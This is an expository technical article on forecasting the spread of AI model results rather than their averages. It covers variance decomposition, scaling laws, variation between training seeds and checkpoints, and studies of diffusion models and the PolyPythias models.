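# Forecasting the Spread of AI Behavior Rather Than Its Average

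## What it means to forecast spread

Forecasts of artificial intelligence usually predict averages, such as the share of a benchmark's tasks that next year's models will complete. Forecasting spread means predicting how far individual results will fall from such an average when something incidental changes, whether that is the random numbers used in training, the wording of a request, or chance variation between attempts. Developers and safety evaluators care about spread because a model with a good average can still fail often enough, or badly enough, to do damage.

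Two models can both average 90% on a test but fail in different ways. Suppose Model A always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest, while Model B fails each task one time in ten, at random. Their scores on a single run of the test look alike. But if each model attempts every task five times, Model A passes 90% of the tasks on all five attempts, and Model B passes only about 59% (0.9^5). If one success in five attempts is enough, Model A still passes 90% and Model B passes nearly all of them. The remedies differ too. An operator can identify the tasks Model A fails and send them elsewhere. Model B has no fixed set of failing tasks, so it helps to give it a second attempt and have some way of checking the answers.

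### The basic measures

Suppose a developer trains the same model five times and changes only the training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The five versions score 86, 89, 90, 91 and 94 out of 100, so their mean is 90. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances are 16, 1, 0, 1 and 16, which add up to 34. Dividing by four, rather than five, because the mean was calculated from the same scores, gives a variance of 8.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.9, and is measured in points, like the scores.

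The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, in this case 3.2%. It allows comparisons between quantities on different scales, such as a test score and the length of an answer, but it can differ greatly between successes and failures on the same tasks. The same five versions failed 14, 11, 10, 9 and 6 tasks in a hundred. The standard deviation of these failures is still 2.9 points, but their mean is 10, so the coefficient of variation is 29%.

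A quantile is the value below which a given share of results falls. The 50% quantile is the median, and only one run in twenty scores below the 5% quantile. A tail rate, such as one harmful answer per million, is the share of results that fall beyond a chosen threshold. If results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation determine every quantile and tail rate. For instance, about 2.3% of results lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. Calculating quantiles and tail rates this way fails when runs fall into two clusters, and it is least reliable for the extreme quantiles that matter most for safety.

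### Where spread comes from

Randomness enters at four stages. The first is the training seed, since a different seed gives a different model from the same recipe. The second is the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training. Scores vary between checkpoints because the weights keep changing until training stops. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion parameters. Third, someone writes a prompt, which they could have worded differently. Finally, the software draws each next word from probabilities the model assigns, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently on each attempt.

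The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability theory, adds these contributions up:

Var(Y) = Var(E(Y | X)) + E(Var(Y | X))

Y is the result, X is one source of randomness, and E stands for an average. If X is the training seed, the first term on the right takes the average result for each seed and measures how much those averages vary. The other term is the variance that remains within a single seed, averaged over seeds. Applying the identity again to that remainder splits off the checkpoint, and then the prompt:

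total variance = variance between seeds + average variance between checkpoints of one run + average variance between prompts for one checkpoint + average variance between answers to one prompt

Variances add, so a standard deviation of 3 points from prompts and 4 points from seeds gives a total standard deviation of 5 points rather than 7. If prompts contribute 1 point and seeds contribute 4, the total is 4.1, and removing the effect of prompts entirely would lower it by only about 0.1 points.

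The identity doesn't require independence, but its later terms are averages, which can hide, for example, that one seed produced a model far more sensitive to wording than the others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives each source its own variance by assuming independent random effects for test items, prompt variants and repetitions, with extra terms for their interactions. The paper separates these random effects from deliberate choices of model, scoring method and temperature (the setting that controls how freely the software samples less likely words). Averaging over more items, prompts or repetitions reduces the random variation but not the differences caused by these choices. For those, the paper recommends reporting how much the result changes from one choice to another.

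Averaging also reduces variance only from sources the evaluator samples repeatedly. Averaging a thousand answers from one trained model makes the effect of variance between answers negligible, but it neither reduces nor reveals the variance between training seeds.

In practice, evaluators often cannot separate neighboring layers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and paraphrases to questions from well-known benchmarks, leaving the correct answers unchanged. They then used the law of total variance to divide the variance in each model's pass/fail results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to wording. Wording accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight (publicly downloadable) models they tested, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But they ran each version of a question only once. When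 a model samples its answers, some of the apparent effect of wording is due to chance, so they treat their figure as an upper bound.

### How much the average already determines

For pass/fail outcomes, the mean determines part of the spread. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and p is the probability of a pass, then the mean is p. A pass is 1−p from the mean and has probability p, while a failure is p from the mean and has probability 1−p. The variance is therefore p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p).

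If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A model that improves from 50% to 99% accuracy therefore shows a 25-fold drop in variance. Anyone who forecast the rise in accuracy could have calculated this drop from it, so the drop is not a separate discovery about consistency.

Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.09, as any model with a 90% average must, but the variance comes from different sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data variance, which comes from some questions being harder than others, from prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question. If pᵢ is the chance of passing question i and p is the average over all questions, data variance is the average of (pᵢ−p)² and prediction variance is the average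 of pᵢ(1−pᵢ), and the two always sum to p(1−p). All of Model A's variance is data variance because every pᵢ is 0 or 1, while all of Model B's is prediction variance because every pᵢ is 0.9. If the same 100 tasks were repeated, Model B's score would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and Model A's would not change. If each repetition used 100 new tasks from the same pool, both scores would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points.

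Wang also compared large numbers of real models in pairs and found that the total noise in the difference between two scores is "highly predictable" from accuracy alone, at close to p(1−p) per question, where p is accuracy. Accuracy doesn't mathematically determine this noise, which also depends on how alike the two models are on each question, but the forecast still relies on the average. The division of the total between prediction noise and data noise was less stable. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, though the total was about the same.

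This arithmetic is even less useful for predicting differences between training runs. On a test of 1,000 tasks with a 90% average, the luck of individual attempts can move a score by a standard deviation of at most 0.95 points. If versions from different seeds differ by much more, the excess must come from training, and p(1−p) can't be used to predict its size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The experimenters held everything but the seed constant and had the model always choose its most likely next word, which removes the randomness of sampling. The usual error bar for their 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between seeds was roughly twice as large. This is one project with one kind of fine-tuning, but a forecaster would have to predict this sort of spread separately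 from the average.

### What "more predictable" has to mean

Spread and average are different quantities, so whether spread is more predictable can depend on how one scores the forecast errors. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 2 points between training seeds, and the true figures turn out to be 84% and 1.5 points. The forecast of spread was closer in points, missing by 0.5 while the forecast of the average missed by 4. But it was further off as a proportion of the true value, with an error of 33% against 5%.

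We can get around this difficulty by comparing each forecast with a naive forecast of the same quantity. Suppose the previous model averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A forecast of no change would have missed the average by 14 points and the standard deviation by 0.3 points. Our forecaster's error was 71% smaller than the naive error for the average but two-thirds larger for the standard deviation, so by this measure only the average was predictable.

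Economists have a formal version of the idea. In *Measuring Predictability*, Diebold and Kilian divide the expected loss of a short-run forecast by that of a long-run forecast, where "loss" is the penalty the forecaster assigns to an error. A ratio near one means that the information available in the short run barely improves the forecast.

How good a forecast of spread looks depends heavily on the naive forecast it is compared with. One option is to assume the spread will be the same as last time. For pass/fail results, a fairer baseline is p(1−p), the variance implied by the predicted average p, because a method that only matches it has added nothing to the forecast of the average. The forecast must also be tested on new cases. A curve fitted to ten models will describe those ten well enough, so the test should use an eleventh model or a benchmark left out of the fit, and the forecaster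 should commit to a number beforehand.

Forecasters also need to state the scale on which they measure spread, because the choice of scale can create a trend. In data from Heineman and colleagues, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across late checkpoints on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 15.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models tend to score higher on such problems, and dividing by a higher mean lowers the ratio even if the scores vary by about the same number of points.

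### Why spread is hard to measure

Even a perfect forecast of spread would often look wrong, because nobody observes the true spread, only an estimate from a limited number of runs. For roughly normal data, Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation Estimators*, put the standard error of an estimated standard deviation at about σ/√(2(n−1)), where σ is the true standard deviation and n the number of runs. As a fraction of σ, that is 35% for 5 runs and 14% for 25. Getting down to 10% takes 51 runs. (The formula is an approximation that improves as n grows, but even at 5 runs it is off by only about a percentage point.)

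The average is much easier to estimate than the spread. If scores have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, five runs estimate the mean to within about 0.9 points, or 1% of its value, but the standard deviation only to within about a third of its value. If those runs give an estimated standard deviation of exactly 2 points, the 90% confidence interval for the true value is 1.3 to 4.7 points, too wide to tell whether one recipe's scores vary twice as much as another's.

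Heineman and colleagues tested this on 30 late checkpoints of a model with seven billion parameters. They treated the standard deviation across all 30 as the true value, drew smaller samples from them a thousand times, and counted how often the sample's standard deviation came within 20% of it. Samples of five were that close 49% of the time on GSM8K and 44% on ARC Challenge, near the 42% expected for normally distributed scores. Samples of twenty were that close 99% and 98% of the time, but they contain most of the 30 checkpoints, which inflates these figures.

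On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by contrast, samples of five or ten checkpoints essentially never came within 20%. This pattern is consistent with a single outlying checkpoint supplying most of the variance. A small sample gives far too low a figure if it misses that checkpoint and far too high a figure if it includes it. Formulas for normal data do not correct for this.

Spread across sampled answers is easier to measure well than spread across training seeds. Evaluators can collect hundreds of answers with little compute, but each new seed requires another training run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They judged this too expensive to repeat for large models, so they used the final checkpoints of a single run as a stand-in.

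Finance has long experience of forecasting spread, and met the same measurement problem. The likely size of tomorrow's exchange-rate move can be forecast because turbulent days cluster together, even though its direction is close to unpredictable. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) used a standard model in which tomorrow's variance depends on the latest squared price change and the previous variance estimate. They fitted it to five years of daily dollar rates against the German mark and the Japanese yen, then forecast each of the next 260 trading days. When they compared the forecasts with the squared change over each whole day, the forecasts explained less than 5% of the variation for either currency. When they instead measured each day's volatility by summing squared price changes over five-minute intervals, the same forecasts explained 48% of the variation for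 the mark and 39% for the yen. The forecasts had looked useless because the squared change over a whole day is a noisy measure of volatility. AI evaluators can similarly reduce noise by sampling many more answers from each model. But currency markets provide a new observation every trading day, while a developer usually trains a large model only once, and a standard deviation between runs can't be calculated from a single run.

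## How well average scores can be predicted

Forecasters usually predict a model's benchmark score in two steps. They estimate how well the planned model will predict text, given the computing power available to train it, and then convert that estimate into a score. The first step is often accurate under controlled conditions, but the second often fails.

### From compute to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. To calculate the loss, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then average over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

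The standard forecast of loss is a power law:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Forecasters fit A, B, α, β and E to the results of small models, then put in the N and D of a large one to predict its loss. The 2022 Chinchilla study estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. With those values, ten times as many parameters cut the model-size term by 54%, and ten times as much data cuts the data term by 48%. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because E stays the same.

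Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. How well it worked depended on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training). When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, and a short search rarely finds settings that bring a small model close to that loss.

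Even well-tuned small runs support only limited extrapolation. The same researchers fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the estimates of E varied widely. E is hard to estimate from the losses of small models until the curve begins to flatten.

The choice of small runs matters too. Developers often train all of them at one ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed why this causes trouble. If D = kN in every run, and α and β are equal, the power law becomes

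L = (A + B/k^α)/N^α + E

The runs then determine the sum A + B/k^α, but not A and B separately. Chinchilla's two exponents differ by only 0.06, so in practice A and B remain very hard to separate. The fitted law may still work for a larger model at the same ratio, but it becomes unreliable at other ratios.

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters to measure the effect. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied freely. The fixed-ratio fit matched its own data more closely, but on held-out models it explained 84% of the variation in loss, compared with 93% for the grid fit. The grid fit's forecasts had the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. For models trained on Wikipedia, the fixed-ratio fit implied making the model about 5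 times larger when compute increases a hundredfold, while the grid fit implied making it about 23 times larger.

Kricheli and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so the repeated comparisons behind the 97.3% vary the curve-fitting but not the training seed. The advantage also disappeared on other groups' published training runs, many of them much larger. Grid-like selections won 47% of comparisons on five collections of fully trained models and 50% on all ten collections they examined.

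### From loss to score

A multiple-choice score starts near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%, so a typical map from loss to accuracy is S-shaped:

score = c + (m − c)/(1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, m the highest score models can reach, L₀ the loss at the midpoint of the climb and s its steepness. Suppose c is 25%, m is 100%, L₀ is 2.0 and s is 10. A model with a loss of 2.4 scores 26%, barely better than guessing. At a loss of 2.0 it scores 62.5%, and at 1.6 it scores 99%. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.01 in the forecast loss shifts the forecast score by almost 2 points.

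A forecaster who has data only from weak models also cannot tell where the curve will level off. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 62.5% and moving the midpoint from 2.0 to 2.07 changes the curve by at most one point at every loss above 2.2. That is less than the standard error of about 1.4 points for a score near 30% on a 1,000-question test. But at a loss of 1.6, the original curve gives 99% and the altered one gives 62%.

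Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores rose in a roughly straight line on only 18 of them (39%), after a simple transformation of the loss such as exponentiating it. On the other 28, scores sometimes fell as loss improved, reversed direction, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate. On some tasks they stayed low and then jumped, and whether a model makes such a jump can depend on its training seed. An S-shaped curve can describe a jump afterwards, so the 39% measures how often a simple extrapolation would have worked, not how often scores follow any regular pattern.

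The trend also depended on details that a forecaster might think unimportant. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on programming code. The researchers also compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On one of these tasks, CommonsenseQA, scores rose cleanly in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices.

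Lourie and Cho returned to the problem in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They still consider scores on individual tasks hard to forecast, but they argue that loss is enough for many engineering decisions. If the pretraining data stays fixed, models with equal loss have about equal abilities. They compared two versions of the standard model architecture and found that accuracy on several tasks followed the same trend against loss for both. A developer could therefore use loss to pick the better architecture, though not to predict its scores. This method stops working when the training data changes.

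Another approach is to forecast a smoother quantity than accuracy, such as the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted a power law to this loss on nine benchmarks, using models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 2% to 13% when they held out results at random. When they held out every model of one size, which is closer to the task of a developer planning a bigger model, the errors ranged from 5% to 24%.

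Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, because a model chooses correctly only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than each of the others. When Singh and colleagues let their models consult retrieved documents, the probability of the correct answer rose more in smaller models, but accuracy rose more in larger ones. A forecast based on answer loss would therefore have ranked the models' accuracy gains in reverse order.

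### Whether one trend fits many models

A forecaster looking beyond a single developer's models needs to know whether the benefit of size is similar from one group of models to the next. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks. They used a random-slopes model, which gives each group its own trend:

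score = μ + βx + Σ(u + vx) + ε

In this equation, x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, so β is the average gain in score from a tenfold increase in size. Each result belongs to several groups, defined by the model's architecture, its contributor, its type of further training, the benchmark, and combinations of these. For each group, u shifts the starting level and v shifts the slope, so if every v were zero, all groups would have the same slope, β. The sum is over the groups a result belongs to, and ε is the remaining error.

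The signal-to-noise ratio is β² divided by the sum of the variances of the v terms. Hardy and colleagues estimated it at 1.12, which makes the standard deviation of the slopes about 94% of the average slope. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds lie between roughly zero and twice the average, and about one in seven is negative, meaning larger models score worse.

Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the variance in slopes, and a forecaster can remove that part by fitting each benchmark separately. Differences between contributors account for another 17%, and differences between architectures for 13%. The leaderboard also contains many modified copies and mixtures of other people's models, so a laboratory forecasting its own next model should face less variety.

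Performance shared across benchmarks followed model size much more consistently. Hardy and colleagues estimated a general factor behind the results on all six tests and found that its slope had a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the slope of raw scores. They caution that the two figures come from different statistical models and are not directly interchangeable. But within the model that produced the 0.97, the slopes for skills specific to each benchmark had reliabilities of only 0.05 to 0.57. Forecasts of broad ability are therefore better supported than forecasts for a particular test.

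### How recent forecasts fared

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line nine months past the break would have predicted a fall of 0.017, but the later line falls by 0.117.

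METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions concerns about the small held-out sample and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, but he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

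The power law relates loss to parameters and data, not to dates, so it can still hold when the trend over time breaks. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that the trend broke because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, forecasters went wrong in guessing when OpenAI would train better models, and anyone predicting next year's scores has to make that guess too.

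The relationship between loss and score has also changed. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart, yet they had similar losses, and thezvi attributes nearly all the progress between them to later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

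Pretraining loss and benchmark scores have changed pace at different times. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability, and the best score on it began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling slowly. Techkoll reports that when the loss began falling faster in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change. METR researchers offer one possible explanation, which is that models may also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A larger gain would raise scores without lowering loss.

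Epoch AI also tested several trend curves by how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. A forecaster would have had no data for fitting that line before the first reasoning models appeared.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes Pachocki's own forecast. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast gives a precise range for the loss but no score on any test, so its accuracy will be hard to judge later.

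A large error in the average also spoils any forecast of spread calculated from it. If a forecaster expects a model to pass half the tasks and it passes 90%, the forecast pass/fail variance, p(1−p), is 0.25, almost three times the actual 0.09.

### The average and the spread on the same models

None of these studies forecast both the mean and the variance of scores for the same models and tasks and then checked both against new results. *Small-Scale Experiments* comes closest, though it deals with loss instead of scores, and its spread comes from varying hyperparameters rather than the training seed.

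The spread narrowed as models grew. The share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers then tried to predict how the whole relationship between settings and loss changes with size. They built several models of it, but none worked consistently, and one that ignored size was a strong baseline. The power law for the best attainable loss, by contrast, had extrapolated successfully across about a tenfold increase in size.

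This favors the average, but the comparison was uneven. Predicting the effect of every combination of settings is harder than predicting one standard deviation, and the power law needed 256 combinations at each size before it worked well. The researchers' explanation is that settings matter so little in larger models that little variation is left to predict. If so, a forecast of no change may be accurate enough to use, even though a more elaborate method cannot improve on it.

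## Variation between training runs and between checkpoints

Training a model twice with the same data and settings but different random numbers produces two different models. Their average scores are usually close, but the models can still disagree on a large share of individual questions, and occasionally one is much worse than the other. Most of what researchers know about this spread comes from small models, which are cheaper to retrain.

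### How one recipe leads to different models

Training changes a model's weights in many thousands of small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would respond to a small change in every weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The software draws the starting weights at random, because neurons that started out identical would all learn the same thing. It also shuffles the data, and the order determines which examples share a batch and when the model trains on them. Some training methods also add random noise. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, learn to recover images from noise, so the software mixes fresh noise into the training images at every step. Language models normally learn without such noise.

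The gradient depends on the current weights, so a difference between two runs at one step changes every later step, and their weights diverge. The models may still behave the same way. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Researchers therefore have to compare the behavior of the finished models to find out how much chance differences in training matter.

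### Retraining an image generator

Some of the most detailed measurements come from image generation. For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred diffusion models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and scored them by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the field's standard measure of quality.

FID compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. An existing image-recognition network, Inception-V3, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. The evaluator summarizes each set as a multidimensional bell curve, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ (which records how the numbers vary together), and calculates the distance between the two curves:

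FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the typical content of the two sets differs, and the second when their variety differs. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. FID applies to a whole set, here 50,000 generated images, so it doesn't measure the quality of a single picture.

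In their main experiment, Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of a mid-sized model, changing only the training seed, and generated ten sets of images from each copy. The average FID was 34.74. The copies' averages ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Between image sets from the same copy, the standard deviation was only 0.14. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as resampling did and accounted for roughly 91% of the total variance.

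Researchers who report an error bar for FID usually get it by resampling from one trained model. Using ten times as many image sets would cut the 0.14 to about 0.04 but leave the 0.44 unchanged.

Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time while holding the others fixed. Training noise alone gave a standard deviation of 0.34, starting weights 0.29 and data order 0.22. If these effects were independent and additive, varying everything at once would give a standard deviation of 0.50, but it gave 0.44. Interactions could explain the difference. For example, if the effect of data order depends on the starting weights, that joint effect contributes to the variance in both experiments, so adding the variances counts it twice. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since a standard deviation estimated from even 25 runs has an error of about 14%.

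Changing the data order gave mostly near-identical scores and a few bad ones, whereas changing the starting weights gave a roughly symmetric spread.

A further experiment tested whether hardware caused the spread between runs. Parallel processors add numbers in varying order, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order, so even two runs with the same seed end up with different weights. When Dufour and colleagues trained 24 models from one seed, the weights typically ended up 5–6% apart, relative to their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.05, less than the variation from resampling. Nearly all the spread between ordinary runs must therefore come from the random choices that the seed controls.

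A difference of 1% or 2% in FID can correspond to a large difference in training compute. For the largest of four model sizes, the luckiest seed scored as well after one million steps as the unluckiest did after two million. The gap is so wide because scores improve very slowly late in training. A researcher who compares two training methods with one run each could mistake a lucky seed for a method that is twice as efficient.

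### Forecasting spread as a percentage of the mean

Dufour and colleagues repeated the measurements for all four model sizes at many points in training, up to two million steps. Across 76 combinations of size and training length, the coefficient of variation between seeds stayed between 0.74% and 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. It did not fall consistently as models grew or trained for longer. If the ratio is roughly constant, anyone who can forecast the mean can also forecast the spread:

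forecast standard deviation = ratio × forecast mean

For a planned model with an expected FID of 20, a ratio of 1.3% gives a standard deviation of 0.26.

As with pass/fail variance, an error in the mean carries over to the spread. Suppose the model's average FID turns out to be 25. If the ratio was exactly right, the true standard deviation is 0.325 and the forecast of 0.26 is 20% too low, just as the forecast of the mean was. If the true ratio was 1.6%, the true standard deviation is 0.40 and the forecast is 35% too low. In general, the errors multiply:

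forecast SD / true SD = (forecast ratio / true ratio) × (forecast mean / true mean)

A constant-ratio forecast of spread can be more accurate in percentage terms than the forecast of the mean only when an error in the ratio happens to offset the error in the mean. A forecaster who expected nearly all training runs to score within two standard deviations of 20, or between about 19.5 and 20.5, would also have been badly wrong about a model that scored 25.

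Dufour and colleagues did not test such a forecast on new models, but the ratios they report for fully trained models allow a rough check. Suppose a forecaster knew each model's mean exactly and borrowed the ratio from the next smaller size:

| Model | Borrowed ratio | Actual ratio | Error in forecast spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B | 0.74% | 1.24% | 40% too low |
| SiT-L | 1.24% | 1.72% | 28% too low |
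| SiT-XL (largest) | 1.72% | 1.42% | 21% too high |

Some of this error is measurement noise. With 20 to 25 seeds per size, a comparison of two standard deviations is uncertain by around 20%, so only the first miss is clearly larger than chance would explain. The method can still be more accurate than a forecast of no change. Between 200,000 and two million steps, the mean FID fell by about half, and the standard deviation shrank by a factor of at most 2.4. At a factor of 2.4, a forecast of no change would have been 140% too high, while assuming a constant ratio of standard deviation to mean would have given a forecast only about 20% too high.

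The ratio also depends on how evaluators generate the images. Most users of these models turn on guidance, a setting that pushes each image toward the requested category. When Dufour and colleagues tuned guidance separately for every combination of training and sampling seed, the mean FID fell to 7.42 and the standard deviation between training seeds fell to 0.050, a ratio of 0.67%. A forecaster who knew the new mean but kept the old ratio of 1.26% would have predicted a standard deviation of 0.093, almost twice the measured value. Guidance also changed which seeds ranked best, with eight of the 25 moving at least five places.

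Expressing the spread as a percentage of the score suits FID, which has a minimum of zero and no maximum. It suits accuracy less well, because a constant percentage would imply that scores spread out more as accuracy approaches 100%, where they have less room to vary. Even for FID, Dufour and colleagues describe their figure of about 1.3% as a calibration target for one combination of model type, dataset and metric, and they leave open whether anyone can predict seed noise without retraining.

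### Fifty language models and two failures

For language models, the closest equivalent is the set of 50 training runs in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended Pythia, a family of openly available models built for research. The set has ten runs, each with a different seed, at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same collection of English documents and the same settings. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the software packed documents into batches. Each run produced 154 checkpoints.

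Average scores were mostly stable across training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues took four tests on which every model did better than guessing, and found only two runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both had 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

None of the 40 smaller models failed this way, so a forecaster who had measured spread only at those sizes would have had no reason to expect outliers at 410 million parameters. The rate of such failures remains very uncertain, because two failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

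Van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs of trouble in the weights. For each checkpoint they calculated summary statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and how much they varied. They then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to sort the checkpoints into five states based on those statistics. Healthy runs passed through the states in order. The two failing runs left one of the middle states too soon, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their test scores dropped.

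The researchers then counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final score. For the models with 410 million parameters, the counts explained 99% of the variation between seeds. This is less impressive than it looks, because the five counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary independently, and four sets of random numbers would explain about 44% of the variation in ten scores on average. The two failed runs also account for much of the variation. At the four smaller sizes, which had no failures, the counts explained between 3% and 75%.

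The signs of trouble looked similar across model sizes. States defined on models with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters worked almost as well when the researchers applied them to the largest models, though states from the 14-million-parameter models did not. The researchers still used the largest models' final scores to fit the prediction, so this was not a true forecast.

A developer would want the warning early enough to stop a bad run. When van der Wal and colleagues used only part of each run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the computing budget, to make a reliable prediction. A prediction that late could still help a developer decide whether to test the finished model more thoroughly. Loss spikes are far simpler to monitor, and they identified the failures perfectly in these 50 runs. But only two runs failed, which is too few to show how often a spike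 would be a false alarm in other models.

### Similar scores, different answers

Runs with almost the same average can give quite different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that two models always choose the same answer, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four options per question, where chance agreement is about 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs of the same recipe would choose different answers on about 37.5% of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement was higher early on because the untrained models all started with the same wrong default answer.

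Averages can hide a lot of disagreement between training runs because the differences largely cancel out. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, average accuracy was 85%, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.24 percentage points. But two versions gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average.

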